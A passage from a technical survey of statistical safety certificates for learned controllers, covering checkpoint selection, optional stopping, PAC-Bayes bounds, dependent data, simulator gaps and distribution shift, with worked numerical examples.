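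The stated 0.99994 holds only if the conditions are also true in that region. Checking them requires knowing the drift and the size of the shocks, which is also enough to simulate the controller. Rollouts would give an unconditional bound on the probability of failure over a fixed time, up to the accuracy of the simulation.

### Testing on many tasks

A general-purpose controller has to work in conditions that vary from one deployment to the next. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats each set of conditions as a task drawn at random from an unknown distribution. In two of the paper's test environments, each task is a simulated walking or running robot whose mass and size vary between about 0.37 and 2.7 times their normal values. The frozen controller receives the robot's mass and size as inputs.

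The certificate bounds the share of tasks in which the controller's average performance falls below a required level B. To compute it, the engineer draws n tasks and runs the controller m times in each. The m runs only estimate the average performance in a task, so the engineer uses them to compute a lower confidence bound that is wrong with probability at most η. The engineer then counts the number k of tasks whose lower bound is below B.

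A few of the other n − k lower bounds may be wrong. The theorem therefore asks only that at least K of them be right, for any K up to n − k, and finds ε from

Pr[at least K of n − k bounds are right] − (1 − β/(n + 1)) = Pr[at most n − K heads in n tosses],

where each bound is right with probability 1 − η and the coin lands heads with probability ε. The division by n + 1 lets the engineer choose the best K after seeing the data.

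Schnitzer and colleagues set η = 0.0001 and β = 0.01. In three of their environments they increased the data from 50 tasks with 100 rollouts each to 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each. They compared the certificates with estimates from ten million rollouts per environment, and the certified share of successful tasks never exceeded the estimated share. Computing a bound took about a hundredth of a second.

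A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound from the same data. Let V be the share of tasks in which the controller falls short of B. Such a task passes the rollout test only if its lower bound is wrong, which has probability at most η. A randomly drawn task therefore fails the test with probability at least (1 − η) · V. Sampled tasks pass or fail independently, so the exact count gives an upper bound on the probability of failing. Dividing that bound by 1 − η gives an upper bound on V. The table shows both bounds when every sampled task passes.

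| Sampled tasks | ε from the theorem | ε from counting failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.072 | 0.023 |

Counting also removes the need for a tiny η. Suppose the requirement is a 90% success rate and each task gets 100 rollouts. With η = 0.0001, a task passes only if all 100 succeed. A controller that succeeds 97% of the time would pass in fewer than 5% of tasks. With η = 0.05, a task can have up to four failures, and the same controller passes in 82% of them. The larger η requires dividing by 0.95, which raises ε from 0.023 to 0.024 when all 200 tasks pass.

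Both bounds require the engineer to choose B in advance. They also describe average performance within a task, which suits a warehouse robot that will work in the same building for months. For a single medical decision, the engineer needs to bound performance on the next run in a new task. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that certifying the next run requires a new task for every rollout, because rollouts from the same task are not independent.

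Suppose a controller always fails on 5% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. An engineer draws 20 tasks and runs the controller 100 times on each. With probability 36%, none of the 20 is a task the controller fails, so all 2,000 runs succeed. If the engineer then treats those runs as independent, they will certify a failure probability below 0.7% with β = 10^-6, although the true value is 5%.

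Schnitzer and colleagues say that their method also applies to controllers trained to adapt quickly to a new task. Such a controller may change its memory, or even its weights, during a run. The certificate still holds if the rule for these changes is fixed and the controller returns to the same initial condition before every run. Whole runs are then independent draws from one distribution, which they would not be if the controller kept what it learned from one run to the next.

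## Samples that are not independent of each other or of the controller

The test with 1,375 clean runs multiplies one probability per run. This calculation is wrong if the runs helped to choose the controller, because the chosen controller will look better on those runs than on new ones. It is also wrong if the runs depend on each other, because a thousand near-copies of one run carry little more information than the run itself. Learning can cause both problems, and they need different fixes.

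### Keeping the best of twenty checkpoints

Training programs usually save copies of the controller's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Suppose an engineer runs twenty checkpoints on the same 200 recorded disturbance sequences and keeps the one with the fewest failures. If every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 5%, each should fail about ten times, but the best one has a 72% chance of failing five times or fewer if the twenty results are independent.

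For a controller fixed in advance, five failures in 200 samples give a certificate of ε = 0.046 with 90% confidence. That certificate is false here, and an engineer who ignores the selection will issue a false certificate 72% of the time, instead of at most 10%.

Because the checkpoints share disturbance sequences, their results may not be independent. If all twenty fail on exactly the same sequences, the selection changes nothing and the chance of a false certificate is 6%. The correction given earlier, dividing β by the number of candidates, covers every case. Each bound is then false with probability at most β/20, so by a union bound the chance that any of the twenty is false is at most

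20 · β/20 = β.

If all twenty bounds hold, the bound for the chosen checkpoint holds regardless of why it was chosen. Dividing β = 0.1 equally among the twenty bounds gives each 0.005, and a checkpoint with five failures in 200 samples is then certified at ε = 0.069.

Correcting for the number of checkpoints tested takes few extra samples per checkpoint. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, a test without failures takes 1,375 runs for a single checkpoint, 1,673 runs per checkpoint when there are twenty, and 2,062 per checkpoint when there are a thousand.

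The checkpoints must exist before the engineer looks at the results. If the engineer studies the failures, changes the reward and trains again, a certificate computed with β/21 doesn't cover the new controller. A union bound would have to include every controller the engineer might have trained in response to any possible result.

Fresh rollouts avoid this problem and often require fewer runs in total. Certifying all twenty checkpoints takes 20 × 1,673 = 33,460 runs. Running each checkpoint 200 times to choose one, then testing that one on 1,375 new runs, takes 20 × 200 + 1,375 = 5,375 runs.

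### Stopping when a test passes

Choosing when to stop testing has the same flaw as choosing a checkpoint. A controller with a 5% failure rate passes the 45-run test with probability 9.9%. If an engineer repeats the test on that controller until it passes, it will pass within seven attempts with probability 52%, and eventually with certainty. Every run is new and independent of the others, but the engineer introduces an error by reporting only the last test.

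Extending a single test and recomputing the bound after every run is also unsafe. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the number of failures will eventually fall any given number of standard deviations below its expected value, so a bound computed with the same β each time will eventually drop below the true failure rate. To check the results several times, an engineer can divide β among the checks. Assigning β/(j(j + 1)) to the j-th check, the series given earlier for repeated retraining, allows an unlimited number of checks.

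### Repetitive scenario design

Some methods deliberately stop at the first solution that passes a test. Calafiore (2016) notes in *On Repetitive Scenario Design* that a solver may be unable to handle thousands of constraints, particularly when each one restricts a whole matrix. His method solves a smaller scenario program, tests the solution, and repeats with new scenarios until a solution passes.

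Calafiore first considers an ideal test that always detects whether V exceeds ε. In the running example with five variables and ε = 0.01, solving once takes 2,334 scenarios. With 524 scenarios, each attempt has at least a 60% chance of producing a good design. The expected number of attempts is at most 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, and the chance of needing more than 23 attempts is at most 0.4^23, which is below one in a billion. Stopping at the first pass is safe here because the ideal test never passes a bad design.

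A real test counts violations among new samples, so it sometimes passes a bad design. Every attempt uses new samples and has the same chances, so the probability that the returned design is bad is

Pr[a design is bad and passes] / Pr[a design passes].

Optional stopping has its effect through the denominator, which is the probability that a design passes the test. When few designs pass, the engineer has to make many attempts, and even a small numerator can give a large fraction. For example, if the test requires 1,375 samples without a violation and the program uses 524 scenarios, only about one attempt in 630 passes in a fully supported problem. Earlier tests rejected a design at the first violation, but Calafiore's version allows violations in a fixed share of the samples.

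For example, use 1,000 scenarios per attempt and accept a design if it violates at most 50 of 10,000 new samples. The scenario theorem limits the chance of a design with V above 0.01 to 2.9%, and Chernoff's inequality limits the chance that such a design passes to 3.7 in a million. A design with V of at most 0.005 occurs with probability at least 56% and passes at least half the time. The returned design is therefore bad with probability at most

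0.029 · 3.7 × 10^-6 / 0.28,

or about four in ten million. The solver now handles fewer than half as many constraints, but each attempt uses 11,000 samples in total. The method reduces the work of optimisation, not the amount of data.

*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* describes similar schemes that solve a sequence of small programs until one passes. The paper's own bound applies to one program and one batch of tests, with the sizes of both fixed beforehand. An engineer who starts again after a bad result has to divide β among the attempts.

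Berger and Jungers study recurring tasks, such as planning a new path whenever the obstacles move. They fit a distribution to the violation probabilities of earlier solutions and use it to choose the number of samples, N, for the next problem. Their analysis leaves out the extra samples needed to measure those probabilities. This omission matters little when a simulator supplies samples easily and solving time grows exponentially with N, but it would matter if each sample required a test flight.

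### PAC-Bayes bounds

A union bound needs a list of candidate controllers, but training selects weights from a continuum. Complexity bounds avoid the need for a list by counting the samples that determined the controller. PAC-Bayes bounds instead measure how far training shifted the choice of controller from a distribution that the engineer fixed beforehand.

Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, apply such a bound to neural controllers. With probability at least 1 − β,

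L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + (1/λ) · [ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) + ln(1/β)] + λC²/(8S).

- θ is the list of controller parameters, which the engineer draws at random from the posterior.
- L(θ) is the controller's expected cost over a new disturbance sequence.
- L̂(θ) is its average cost over the S recorded sequences, which must be independent.
- p is the density of the prior, a distribution over controllers that does not depend on those sequences.
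- q is the density of the posterior, which may depend on the sequences in any way.
- C is an upper limit on the cost of a run, and costs are never negative.
- λ is a positive number that the engineer fixes in advance.

The probability is over both the recorded sequences and the random draw of θ. Despite their names, the prior and posterior need not be related by Bayes' rule.

The proof starts with one fixed controller. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(λ(L − L̂)) over all possible datasets is at most exp(λ²C²/(8S)). This still holds after averaging over controllers drawn from the prior. Drawing from the posterior instead multiplies each controller's weight by q/p, and subtracting ln(q/p) in the exponent cancels this factor. Markov's inequality then gives the bound.

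The PAC-Bayes bound is closely related to the union bound for checkpoints. Suppose the prior gives each of twenty checkpoints probability 1/20 and the posterior puts all its weight on the chosen one. Then q/p = 20, and the term in square brackets becomes ln(20/β), the same as replacing β with β/20 in the union bound. If cost is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, L is the violation probability. With five failures in 200 runs and β = 0.1, the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.140 at the best λ. The exact binomial bound at β/20 is 0.069, so this PAC-Bayes bound is a poor choice for a short list of checkpoints.

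For a continuum, Boroujeni and colleagues use the posterior that minimises the average of the bound:

q(θ) proportional to p(θ) · exp(−λL̂(θ)).

A large λ concentrates the posterior on controllers that did well on the data, while a small λ keeps it close to the prior. The paper sets λ = √(8S · ln(1/β))/C.

In their main experiment, two simulated robots must pass through a narrow gap without hitting each other or the obstacles. The dynamics are known, and only the starting state is random. The controllers are neural networks of two types with about 900 parameters each, and the dataset contains 32 sequences. The table compares ordinary training with the best and worst of their methods, averaged over five repetitions. The collision figures include repeated collisions within a run.

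| Network type and method | Collisions in training | Collisions in 500 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| First type, ordinary training | 0.25% | 5.27% |
| First type, PAC-Bayes | 0.00–0.78% | 0.69–0.90% |
| Second type, ordinary training | 0.00% | 4.64% |
| Second type, PAC-Bayes | 0.03–0.75% | 0.65–0.91% |

The improvement is clear for the second network type. For the first, the confidence interval for ordinary training is 5.27 ± 6.16 percentage points, which includes zero, so five repetitions are not enough to tell whether there is an improvement.

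The certificates are much weaker than the measured results. They bound a cost rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, not the probability of a collision. With 32 sequences and β = 0.1, the ln(1/β) and C² terms add 0.19 to the bound, although the measured test costs are only 0.07 to 0.09. The q/p term raises the bound further on average. With the prior that Boroujeni and colleagues first used, the computed bound exceeded 1 for up to 128 sequences. They therefore use some of the data to learn a better prior and the rest to compute the bound, which brings it below 1 with as few as four sequences.

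Their simplified bound also assumes that θ comes from the exact posterior, but in the robot experiment they draw it from an approximation. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to those controllers, although all the measured costs were below the bounds. By comparison, if a frozen controller completed 32 fresh runs without a collision, that would certify a collision probability of at most 0.069 with the same 90% confidence.

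To improve performance, they also draw ten controllers from the posterior and keep the one that performs best on resampled training data. They replace β with β/10 for each controller so that the guarantee holds for whichever one they keep. The chosen controller's test cost was 8% lower than the average test cost of 100 controllers drawn singly.

### Cutting one long run into blocks

A delivery robot that works around the clock produces one long run instead of many separate ones. If its battery is low in one minute, it is probably still low in the next, so neighbouring segments of the run are not independent. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that they are not exchangeable, which also rules out the standard conformal guarantee.

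Dependence often fades with time, a property called mixing. The mixing coefficient m(a) measures how much the past still affects events at least a steps later. It is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the past and those later events, and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The literature calls this β-mixing, but that β is unrelated to the confidence level.

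The blocking argument uses this coefficient. Cut a run of n steps into 2μ blocks of a steps each and discard every second block, so that the remaining μ blocks are a steps apart. Now replace these blocks one by one with independent ones. Each of the μ − 1 replacements changes the probability of any event by at most m(a). A guarantee for μ independent blocks therefore also holds for the real ones after adding

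(μ − 1) · m(a)

to β. The effective sample size is μ = n/(2a).

Suppose the robot makes ten decisions per second, its behaviour has settled into a steady pattern, and m(a) halves every ten seconds, so that m(a) = 2^(−a/100). An engineer checks one 100-step segment in each retained block and wants ε = 0.01 with β = 10^-6. Giving half of β to the usual test requires μ = 1,444 clean segments. Giving the other half to dependence requires m(a) ≤ 3.5 × 10^-10, which means blocks of 3,143 steps. The run must then last

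2 · 3,143 · 1,444 = 9,076,984 steps,

or ten and a half days. It contains about 90,770 segments of 100 steps, but they count as only 1,444 independent ones.

The result depends heavily on how fast the dependence fades. If m(a) were 1/a, the same certificate would take more than 26,000 years of operation. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* states that mixing arguments multiply the required number of observations by the mixing time.

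Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, objects that the mixing coefficient is usually unknown and hard to estimate from the data. This is a serious problem, because an engineer who assumes too small a value gets a false certificate. Lauer's other objection, that mixing bounds can't reach the β near 10^-9 that scenario methods often need, is less serious and isn't true in general. In the robot example, lowering β from 10^-6 to 10^-9 only about doubles the length of the run.

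### Lauer's bound for dependent scenarios

Lauer proposes scenario bounds that don't use mixing at all. The theorem covers any stationary sequence of scenarios, meaning one whose joint distribution stays the same when shifted in time. If the possible designs have VC dimension D, and a design satisfies all sampled constraints, its violation probability is supposedly at most ε with confidence 1 − β when the number of scenarios is at least

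(5/ε) · (D · ln(40/ε) + ln(4/β)).

This is the same number as for independent scenarios, so dependence would cost nothing.

The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is the one-variable program that returns the largest of the sampled scores, with each score uniform between 0 and 1. Its VC dimension is 1, so the formula requires 11,748 scenarios at ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6. If all 11,748 scores are copies of a single draw, the sequence is stationary and the program returns that one score. A new score exceeds it with probability above 1% whenever the draw is below 0.99. The violation probability is therefore too high 99% of the time, instead of at most once in a million.

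The error is in a step that compares each scenario with an independent copy and then randomly flips the sign of each difference. Each difference has a symmetric distribution, so flipping its sign leaves its own distribution unchanged. But the proof flips all the signs independently, which is valid only if the joint distribution also stays the same. Independent flips change the joint distribution when there are 11,748 copies of one score.

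Lauer leaves open whether the sharper theorem for convex programs extends to dependent scenarios. Blocking extends it when the mixing coefficient is known. The engineer takes one scenario from each retained block, uses μ in place of N in the theorem, and adds (μ − 1) · m(a) to β.

### Rollouts recorded during learning

Blocking doesn't help with rollouts recorded while a controller was learning. Each update depends on the earlier rollouts and changes the distribution of later ones, so the sequence isn't stationary. Lauer notes that for nonstationary sequences, the bounds apply to the average risk over the distributions that produced the data, which provides little information about future samples.

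Such a record still supports a guarantee about that average. Suppose each of N rollouts starts afresh with new disturbances, and controller π_i produces rollout i. Given everything that happened before, rollout i is clean with probability 1 − V(π_i). Let a running value start at 1, with each clean rollout i dividing it by 1 − V(π_i) and any failure setting it to zero. Its expected value stays at 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/β with probability at most β.

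If all N rollouts are clean, the final number is one divided by the product of the factors 1 − V(π_i). With confidence 1 − β, that product is then at least β, and it follows that

average of V(π_i) ≤ 1 − β^(1/N).

This is the formula for a frozen controller, with the average failure rate across controllers replacing the failure rate of a single controller. For β = 10^-6, 1,375 failure-free rollouts recorded during learning are enough to certify that the controllers that produced them fail at most 1% of the time on average.

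However, the engineer usually wants to deploy the last controller. The final update may have made it unsafe, and none of the recorded rollouts would show this. Freezing that controller and running 1,375 new rollouts gives a certificate for it alone.

### Rollouts from one learned simulator

A learned simulator is a model fitted to recorded data that predicts how the real system will respond. All its rollouts share the same fitting errors. With the simulator held fixed, the rollouts can be independent of each other, and a certificate correctly bounds the failure rate inside the simulator. More rollouts make that bound more precise but don't reduce the difference between the simulator's failure rate and the real one.

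In the earlier example, a car travelling at 14 metres per second brakes 16 metres from a stationary pedestrian. Suppose the simulator has learned a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, but the car slows by only 6 on the real road. In the simulator, the car always stops after 14 metres, two metres short of the pedestrian, so even a million simulated runs would not reveal the error. On the road, it needs 14²/(2 · 6) = 16.3 metres and hits the pedestrian every time.

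The shared error also limits the overall confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training data produce a simulator in which a dangerous controller never fails. That controller will then be certified with probability at least 10%, however many rollouts are simulated and however small the stated β is. Leaving longer gaps between rollouts doesn't help, since every rollout has the same error.

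An engineer could train several simulators on separate datasets and count each one as a single sample, as multi-task certification does with tasks. This would show how much the result varies with the training data, but it would not reveal an error common to all the simulators, such as a missing physical effect.

In *Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints*, Ashoori, Aminzadeh and colleagues (2025) warn that errors from fitting a model first can carry over into the final safety guarantee. They instead propose a method that doesn't select a single model.

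### One trajectory and a known structure

Ashoori and colleagues assume that the system has the form

x_{t+1} = A · M(x_t) + B · Q(x_t) · u_t + w_t,

where M and Q contain known polynomial terms, A and B are unknown matrices, and the disturbance w_t stays within a known bound. They collect one short run and look for a controller and a barrier certificate that work for every A and B consistent with it.

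For example, suppose a system follows x_{t+1} = a · x_t + w_t, where a is unknown and w_t is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the state goes from 2 to 1.7, a must lie between 0.80 and 0.90. If it then goes from 1.7 to 1.5, a must also lie between 0.82 and 0.94, which leaves 0.82 to 0.90. This conclusion doesn't require the steps to be independent, even though the second starts where the first ended, because each step rules out values of a by arithmetic.

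The run has to be informative. A step that starts at x = 0.1 would rule out very little, because it leaves a range of width 2 for a. Trajectory methods therefore often require persistent excitation, a rank condition on the data which ensures that the run covers enough of the system's behaviour. Ashoori and colleagues shorten the necessary run by adding approximate parameter values from physics, with bounds on their errors.

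The resulting guarantee covers every disturbance within the bound and contains neither ε nor β. Under a stronger condition, it holds for all time. The guarantee does not apply if the polynomial terms, the disturbance bound or the limits from physics are wrong.

*Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) replaces the worst-case bound on each disturbance with bounds on its mean and covariance. This can make the conditions much easier to satisfy. For noise spread uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, the largest squared value is 0.04 but the average is 0.013. In one test system, the method using the worst-case bound found no safe controller, while Lavaei's did.

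Lavaei estimates the average of the squared noise from N runs that start from the same state and receive the same inputs, but have independent noise. States within a run still depend on each other. The β for the error in the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. With one state variable, Gaussian noise with mean zero, runs of 20 steps and a tolerance equal to the noise variance, the formula gives β = 40/N. Reaching β = 0.05 takes 800 runs, and reaching 10^-6 takes 40 million. Lavaei notes that with sharper inequalities, β falls exponentially with N for bounded or light-tailed noise.

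Both methods design a new controller rather than certify an existing neural network. Scenario methods can certify an existing network without knowing the form of the dynamics, but they need independent runs.

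## Deployment under a different distribution

A certificate limits how often the controller fails under P, the distribution that produced the samples. In use, the controller may face a different distribution, Q. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, list common reasons for the difference, such as a new region, season or operating condition. The environment may also change in response to the controller itself, in which case Q depends on which controller the engineer deploys.

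### Two ways to carry a certificate over

If ρ is the total variation distance between P and Q, no event's probability differs by more than ρ between them. The probability of an unsafe run under Q is therefore at most

V_Q ≤ V_P + ρ ≤ ε + ρ.

The confidence stays at 1 − β because the distance covers all events at once, including those that depend on the samples, such as a new run violating a fitted barrier.

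More samples lower ε but not ρ, because ρ depends on street conditions rather than the number of simulated runs. With ρ = 0.02, the bound is 0.03 after 1,375 clean runs and 0.021 after 13,809, and it never falls below 0.02. Suppose it snows on 2% of real trips and never in the simulator. A car that never fails on dry roads but always crashes in snow has a failure rate of exactly 0.02, so the bound is tight. If the car handles snow well, the bound is too high, but dry simulated runs can't show which is the case.

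The other bound uses likelihood ratios. If no event is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then

V_Q ≤ M · V_P ≤ Mε.

More samples help when M is finite. With M = 4, certifying 1% under Q requires ε = 0.0025 under P, which takes 5,520 clean runs instead of 1,375. In the snow example, M is infinite because the simulator never produces snow. If the engineer makes it snow in 0.5% of simulated runs, M drops to 4.

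Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, extend the likelihood-ratio bound to scenario programs. The engineer only needs to replace ε with ε/M in the theorem's sum. They also compare several distance measures on 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they look for the sampling distribution closest to all 25.

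The likelihood ratio is M = 2.05, so the violation probability under the sampling distribution can be as high as 0.0049 and still meet a target of ε = 0.01 in deployment. The total variation distance is 0.24, so a bound based on that distance alone cannot guarantee 1%, however small the violation probability is under the sampling distribution.

The price is a wider sampling distribution. Its standard deviation is 2.03, compared with 1.59 for total variation. If the sampling distribution has mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂, and the real one has μ and σ, then

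M = (σ̂/σ) · exp( (μ̂ − μ)² / (2(σ̂² − σ²)) ).

When the means differ, M grows without limit as σ approaches σ̂. The value 2.05 therefore covers those 25 distributions but not every distribution between them. For example, a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 2 is within the same ranges, but its M would be above 100.

Heinlein and colleagues also tested the bound on a model predictive controller. It planned with 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square, while the real disturbances came only from the four corners, which make up a quarter of the area. M is therefore 4, which raises the bound on the average violation probability from 0.2% to 0.8%. The measured violation rate was only slightly below the bound, presumably because violations occur mostly under large disturbances, which the shift made four times as likely. The bound based on total variation distance would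 have been useless here, because that distance is 0.75.

### Small changes add up over a run

Suppose further training slightly changes a certified controller. In every state, the old and new action distributions are within total variation distance η of each other. To compare the rollouts, start both controllers in the same state and give them the same disturbances. While the two runs are still identical, we can draw the next two actions jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − η, without changing either controller's own action probabilities. The runs then stay identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − η)^H. Only runs that separate can make an event more likely under one controller than under the other, so

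ρ ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^H ≤ Hη.

With ε = 0.003, η = 0.001 and H = 200, the certified bound rises to 0.003 + 0.2 = 0.203. The original certificate took 4,599 clean runs at β = 10^-6, whereas certifying the new controller from scratch at 0.203 would take only 61 at the same β.

The bound is nearly tight for a robot on a narrow ledge if every changed action makes it fall. Its failure rate would then be 0.184, which is also the value of the certified bound when 1 − (1 − η)^H replaces Hη. The bound is far too pessimistic for a car that now brakes a little harder, because a changed action may do no harm or later actions may correct it.

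The bound Hη also assumes the largest change in every state. If η(x) is the distance between the two controllers' action distributions in state x, the probability that the runs separate at step t is at most the average of η(x_t) over the old controller's rollouts. If the distributions differ by 0.01 in 1% of the steps and agree in the rest, the sum of these averages over 200 steps is 200 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 0.02, whereas Hη is 2. An engineer can estimate the sum by evaluating both networks on the states in the old rollouts.

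For a deterministic controller, η(x) is 1 wherever the action changes at all. Comparing the distributions of the next state is more useful, because the disturbance makes them overlap when the change is small. Suppose the disturbance is normal with standard deviation s, and the new action shifts the next state by 0.01s. The total variation distance is then 0.004 per step, which adds up to 0.8 over 200 steps.

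The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, gives a much tighter bound on ρ here. The divergence is 0.00005 per step and 0.01 over the whole run. By Pinsker's inequality, ρ is at most the square root of half the divergence over the whole run, or 0.071. For changes of this kind, the bound grows with the square root of H instead of with H.

Likelihood ratios multiply across time steps, so a ratio of 1.01 per step can grow to 7.3 over 200 steps, and a ratio of 1.1 can grow to about 190 million. The bound Mε is therefore most useful when the shift affects something sampled once per run, such as the weather or the starting position.

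### Learned disturbances

An engineer may train a generative model on recorded gusts or pedestrian tracks and use it to produce as many disturbance sequences as the test needs. The certificate then holds for the model's distribution.

A classifier trained to tell real sequences from generated ones can give a lower bound on ρ. If half of the test cases are real, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so a classifier that is right 60% of the time shows that ρ is at least about 0.2. A classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't show that ρ is small, because a better classifier may be able to tell the sequences apart.

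With camera images, by contrast, a classifier may always be able to tell rendered images from real ones, which makes ρ equal to 1 even if the car drives identically on both. A controller that can recognise the simulator could also behave differently in simulation than on the road, and simulated rollouts would not reveal the difference.

Comparing the safety score g of whole runs is more useful, because the failure rate depends only on the score's distribution. The relevant measure is the largest gap between the score's two cumulative distributions. Estimating that gap to within 0.01 at β = 10^-6 takes about 72,500 real runs with the standard inequality for cumulative distributions, whereas 1,375 real runs without a failure would directly certify a failure rate of at most 1%. If replaying disturbances is realistic, the engineer can instead keep some recorded sequences out of the generative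 model's training data and test the controller on those.

An engineer who knows how conditions will change can transform the samples instead of adding a penalty to ε. Cheng and colleagues describe transport maps, which turn each sample from P into a sample from Q. For example, an engineer could multiply every recorded gust by 1.2 and run the controller on the result. The certificate then holds for the stronger wind with the same ε, provided that 1.2 is the correct factor.

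### Simulators that differ from the real system

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses the one-variable scenario program to estimate a simulator's largest prediction error. The engineer draws N states and input sequences, runs each on the real system and in the simulator, and records the largest difference. With N = 1,375 and β = 10^-6, the one-variable bound implies that a new comparison gives a larger difference with probability at most 1%.

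The engineer can then add a worst-case error of that size to the simulator. In the earlier example, the simulated car slows by 7 metres per second squared and the real car by only 6, so their speeds diverge by 0.1 metres per second every tenth of a second. If the simulator can weaken the brakes by that much at every step, the simulated car also needs 16.3 metres to stop, and the test now shows it hitting the pedestrian 16 metres away.

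The weak point is the distribution of the comparisons, which the engineer chooses in advance. Like a uniform distribution over states, it may give little weight to the situations the controller actually reaches.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) avoids this by bounding the gap at every state and action, with a stated confidence. The bound can be small where two descriptions of the system agree and large elsewhere. It depends on a Lipschitz constant, so it again requires samples close to every state. It applies to the simulator's average next state, so it does not limit how far a single random step may stray from that average.

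### Wear, weather and the age of the data

Brakes wear and seasons change, so the distance between P and Q may grow with time. If the distribution moves by at most r per day in total variation, a certificate that bounds the violation probability by ε today bounds it by ε + rt after t days. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.0001, the bound reaches 0.02 after 100 days.

Drift also limits how much old data can help. Suppose a fleet with an unchanged controller makes 100 independent test runs a day, none of which fails. The average failure probability over the recorded days is then at most 1 − β^(1/N), by the same argument as for rollouts recorded during learning. Today's failure probability can exceed that average by at most r times the average age of the data. For r = 0.0001 and β = 10^-6, this gives:

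| Days of data | Limit on the average | Added for drift | Certified ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0137 | 0.0006 | 0.0143 |
| 53 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 0.0053 |
| 365 | 0.0004 | 0.0183 | 0.0187 |

A year of clean data gives a worse certificate than ten days. The best length is about 53 days, and the engineer has to set it before looking at the results. The value of r has to come from earlier records or physical knowledge, such as how fast brake pads wear, and a sudden frost would violate the assumption.

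An engineer can give old data less weight instead of dropping it. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) compares such schemes on a single-item decision problem. When the drift was slight, treating all data equally gave the lowest cost. As the drift increased, equal weights did poorly and methods that allowed for a worst case did comparatively better. The paper recommends triangular weights as a rule of thumb.

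Berger and Jungers planned paths around obstacles whose positions shifted over time, weighting each data point in proportion to its time step. In their experiments, the violation probability stayed below ε at least as often as they required, but no theorem guarantees this.

### Reweighting the samples

If the engineer knows the likelihood ratio w = q/p for every sample, where p and q are the densities of P and Q, the old data can replace new data. The engineer can keep each run with probability w/M and discard the rest. The remaining runs are independent draws from Q, so every theorem for independent samples applies to them. On average, a fraction 1/M of the runs is kept, so with M = 4 the engineer needs about 5,500 runs to keep 1,375, which is almost exactly the number required by the bound Mε. The advantage of reweighting is that it also removes failures that are rare under Q.

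Conformal prediction has a weighted version too, published by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, which takes a quantile of the weighted scores.

Besides a known ratio, reweighting requires that only the frequency of inputs changes, while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) makes this assumption when it applies reweighting to language models. More rain in the same city can satisfy this condition, but worn brakes violate it because the same braking command on the same street now leads to a longer stopping distance.

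Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested reweighting on classifiers that answer a user's request only when they are confident enough, with a target of 90% correct answers. When the share of requests outside the classifiers' scope rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers were correct. Reweighting with the exact ratios raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the classifiers then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated ratios, they answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, short of the target.

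### Worst cases within a Wasserstein ball

Likelihood ratios don't help if the real disturbances never occur in the simulator, even when they differ only slightly from simulated ones. The Wasserstein distance handles this case. It is the smallest average distance we must move samples from P to turn them into samples from Q. A Wasserstein ball of radius θ around P contains every distribution within distance θ of P.

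To use it in a scenario program, require each sampled constraint to hold for every disturbance within distance r of the sample. Turning P into Q moves samples by at most θ on average, so by Markov's inequality at most a share θ/r of them move farther than r. All others stay within the margin, which gives

V_Q ≤ ε + θ/r.

If pedestrians' positions differ from the simulated ones by one centimetre on average, and the design tolerates one metre, the shift adds 0.01. A larger margin reduces this term but makes the car drive more cautiously, and may leave no design that satisfies all the constraints.

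In *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024) study scenario programs with such margins when every sample comes from a different distribution. Each sample has its own radius, so an engineer could give older samples a wider margin. Adding the margins keeps a convex program convex, so it still has at most d support constraints. The paper derives sample sizes for convex and non-convex problems, and these match the known sample sizes when the distribution doesn't change.

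Some methods place the ball around the N recorded samples instead of around P. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) gives an exact test for this case. The test adds up the distances to the unsafe set from the εN samples closest to it. The violation probability is at most ε for every distribution in the ball exactly when this sum is at least θN, because an adversary can move the samples by a total distance of θN and will move the closest ones first.

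With 1,000 samples and ε = 0.05, the test uses the 50 samples nearest to failure. If their average distance from failure is 0.4 metres, those distances sum to 20 metres. Dividing that sum by 1,000 gives the radius the design tolerates, which is 2 centimetres.

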